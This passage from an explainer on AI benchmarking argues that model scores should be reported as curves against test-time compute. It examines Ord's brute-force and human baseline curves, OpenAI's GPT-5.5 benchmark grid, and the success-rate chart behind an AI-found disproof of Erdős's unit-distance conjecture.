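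Measuring a curve also costs more than measuring a single point, but the extra cost can be small. If a developer already spends $10,000 to test a model on 100 questions at $100 each, adding points at $10 and $1 a question costs another $1,100, or 11%. Even if each budget is half the next larger one instead of a tenth, all the smaller runs together cost no more than the largest. Running older or rival models over the same range costs more, but the developer can reuse those results as long as the benchmark stays the same.

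Time is harder to save. According to Brown, OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so a month-long test would use up much of the time before the next release. His example is the "/goal" command, which sets a model working towards a stated aim. Some of the first runs took more than a week, so it took users at least that long to realise how much the command could do. A developer that waited for such results before each release would fall behind its competitors. It could instead run shorter tests and project the results to longer runs, but the projection would add its own error.

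Rankings can change with the budget, which makes it hard for a leaderboard to put one model at the top. Brown's approach doesn't produce a single ranking, and it shouldn't, because that would hide the change. A leaderboard could show the ranking at two or three stated budgets.

Some benchmarks don't need a curve. Brown compares factual recall to asking for Abraham Lincoln's birth date, which a person who doesn't know it won't work out in a week of thought. Models do improve at recall with a little thinking time, but a single score loses little as long as the budget covers that short early rise. Sudoku is the other extreme, because a model can keep trying combinations until one satisfies all the rules. A single score on a test that resembles sudoku can be almost meaningless.

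The main obstacle may be habit. People expect the grid because every company publishes it. Brown says researchers at other companies agree that benchmark results should have a compute axis, but then cite this expectation.

### Two more curves to draw

Ord wrote in the January 2025 essay for Forethought that developers who want to show impressive scaling should plot their model alongside two other curves, one for brute force (repeated sampling) and one for people.

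The brute-force curve shows whether a longer attempt achieves more than several short ones. The human curve shows whether a flat stretch comes from the task or from the model. Ord's example of good practice is a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks, with time along the horizontal axis. On that chart, the models' curves flatten while the human curve keeps climbing past them, so the tasks leave room for improvement.

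A brute-force curve costs little to produce when a program can check the answers. Human curves are expensive and sometimes impossible to produce, as METR's attempt to reconstruct the hours behind a few NanoGPT records shows. A missing human curve is therefore weaker evidence that a developer is hiding something than a missing brute-force curve, although Ord suggests that developers who provide neither these curves nor an overlapping range may be hiding something.

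### What developers publish

OpenAI's April 2026 release post, *Introducing GPT-5.5*, has a benchmark grid with columns for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), Pro is the same underlying model with parallel test-time compute. The two columns are therefore two points on one model's compute curve, but the grid doesn't show how much compute each point used.

Read that way, the grid shows mixed results for Pro. It scores 90.1% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, against 84.4% for the ordinary setting. On GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals, Pro scores slightly lower, at 82.3% against 84.9%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Pro scores 39.6% against 35.4%. Those percentages would be consistent with Pro solving 19 of 48 problems and the ordinary setting solving 17. A difference of two problems is too small to establish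 a gain, and the grid doesn't show how much extra compute Pro used.

The system card also generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This is more careful than ignoring the setting, but OpenAI must judge in advance where extra compute matters, which a curve would show.

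ARC Prize plots scores against cost. Its 2024 post on o1 noted that OpenAI had fixed how much compute the model used, though it could have let outside developers choose. Effort settings have since given developers some of that control, so evaluators can now draw at least a rough curve themselves.

### The unit-distance problem

OpenAI does sometimes publish a curve. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased reasoning model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and included a chart of success rate against test-time compute.

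The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that the best possible number grows only as

*n*^(1 + ε),

where ε shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

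After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the chart shows that the internal model succeeds only half the time at its maximum token budget.

### Reading the unit-distance chart

OpenAI's text describes the horizontal axis only as "test-time compute", and readers have interpreted this differently. Understanding AI treats it as a token budget, while Rybin, in *Understanding LLM Math Capabilities via Search*, describes what appears to be the same curve as doublings of reasoning tokens. The two can differ considerably, since a budget is only a maximum. In the Hacker News thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, one commenter asked what "peak compute" meant and whether the model had worked for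 a minute or a month.

The published reasoning gives a rough lower limit on how long the original run took. Latent Space reports that it is about 125 pages long, and OpenAI calls it abridged. At 500 words a page and three words for every four tokens, that is about 83,000 tokens. Writing them would take nearly half an hour at 50 tokens a second, which Rybin treats as a typical speed. A one-minute run is therefore very unlikely, but the full reasoning could be many times longer, so this evidence doesn't rule out a month.

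The vertical axis shows how often the models solved one problem, so 50% means that about half the attempts at that problem succeeded, not that the model solved half of a set of problems. The original success was therefore not a fluke, at least for a model with the largest budget. "Success rate" suggests pass@1, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its text whether an attempt is one continuous run or several runs that share a budget.

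The text also doesn't explain who or what graded the attempts. It probably wasn't a proof checker. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the original proof was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof uses. OpenAI may have used people or another model, and either would have had the verified disproof for comparison, which isn't available to someone with an unsolved problem.

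Grading errors would distort the left of the curve most, where success rates are lowest. If a grader accepted 5% of wrong proofs, a true success rate of 0% would appear as 5%, and a true rate of 50% would appear as 52.5%.

The slope should be compared with Ord's brute-force curve rather than judged like the slope of o1's AIME scores, because a single problem has no spread of difficulty to stretch the curve out. If a model succeeds 5% of the time at some budget, repeated attempts with a perfect verifier would succeed about 10% of the time for twice the compute, 19% for four times, 34% for eight times and 56% for sixteen times. If one long attempt does better than this at the same total compute, lengthening the attempt is a better use of compute than repeating it. If it does worse, several short attempts are the better choice, provided that something can recognise a correct proof.

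Rybin made this comparison and found that longer reasoning improved the success rate faster than parallel sampling did. One likely reason is that a long proof may not fit into a small budget. If a successful attempt needs 200,000 tokens, a model stopped at 100,000 will fail however often it tries. Rybin's result is good evidence that longer attempts help on this problem, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the extra tokens to correct itself, to explore more approaches or just to finish writing.

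Understanding AI cites the 50% rate to support a different point, that OpenAI could have run the problem many times before a model solved it. At the largest budget, a model would need two attempts on average. But Brown told No Priors that the first disproof came at "a pretty low budget", where the success rate may have been much lower. If it was 2%, OpenAI would have needed 50 attempts on average. OpenAI's text doesn't give the number of earlier attempts or show where the original run falls on the axis.

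There is no dollar figure either. Brown calls the original run "dirt cheap". For GPT-5.5, Brown guesses that a general-purpose system could have found the disproof for between $1,000 and $100,000, a range too wide to show whether the newer model was cheaper. Brown also expects the cost of this disproof to fall 10- to 100-fold with each new model. With four releases a year, even a 10-fold fall each time would reduce the cost 10,000-fold in a year, far more than the average fall Roodman and Bye measured.

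The chart would need a curve for an older model under the same conditions to show that the internal model could do something new. There is some evidence that GPT-5.5 was close. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got the disproof from GPT-5.5 with a small hint. Brown describes a similar method, in which a person repeatedly asks GPT-5.5 for a list of strategies and tells it to pursue a promising one. This isn't a fair comparison with an unaided attempt, because the person choosing the strategy already knows where the solution lies.

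Brown answers that a program could pursue every strategy on the list without knowing which is right. With 50 strategies at $200 each, for example, the search would cost $10,000. This is plausible, but Brown presents it as something GPT-5.5 could probably do, not as a completed test. A Hacker News commenter who tried the problem with GPT-5.5 Pro before the announcement gave up because the model made so many mistakes. One abandoned attempt is little evidence against Brown's claim, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail 19 times out of 20.

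The 50% at the right-hand end of the curve is best read as the rate at the largest budget OpenAI plotted, which may not be the model's limit. Latent Space reports that OpenAI said it hadn't pushed the model as far as it could go.

Its precision depends on the number of attempts, which OpenAI's text omits. Five successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range would be about 40% to 60%.

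The choice of problem matters more than anything else on the chart when the claim is about open problems in general. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and drew the curve for one it had already solved. Fresh attempts can give a fair success rate for that problem, but not for open problems in general. In Adamczewski and Bloom's later test, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of open Erdős conjectures in single attempts. The conditions were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 50% would be far too high as a general success rate on open conjectures.

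Testing later models on the same problem won't reliably show how much they have improved, because the disproof has been public since May 2026 and a model that finds it with very few tokens may have learned it in training.
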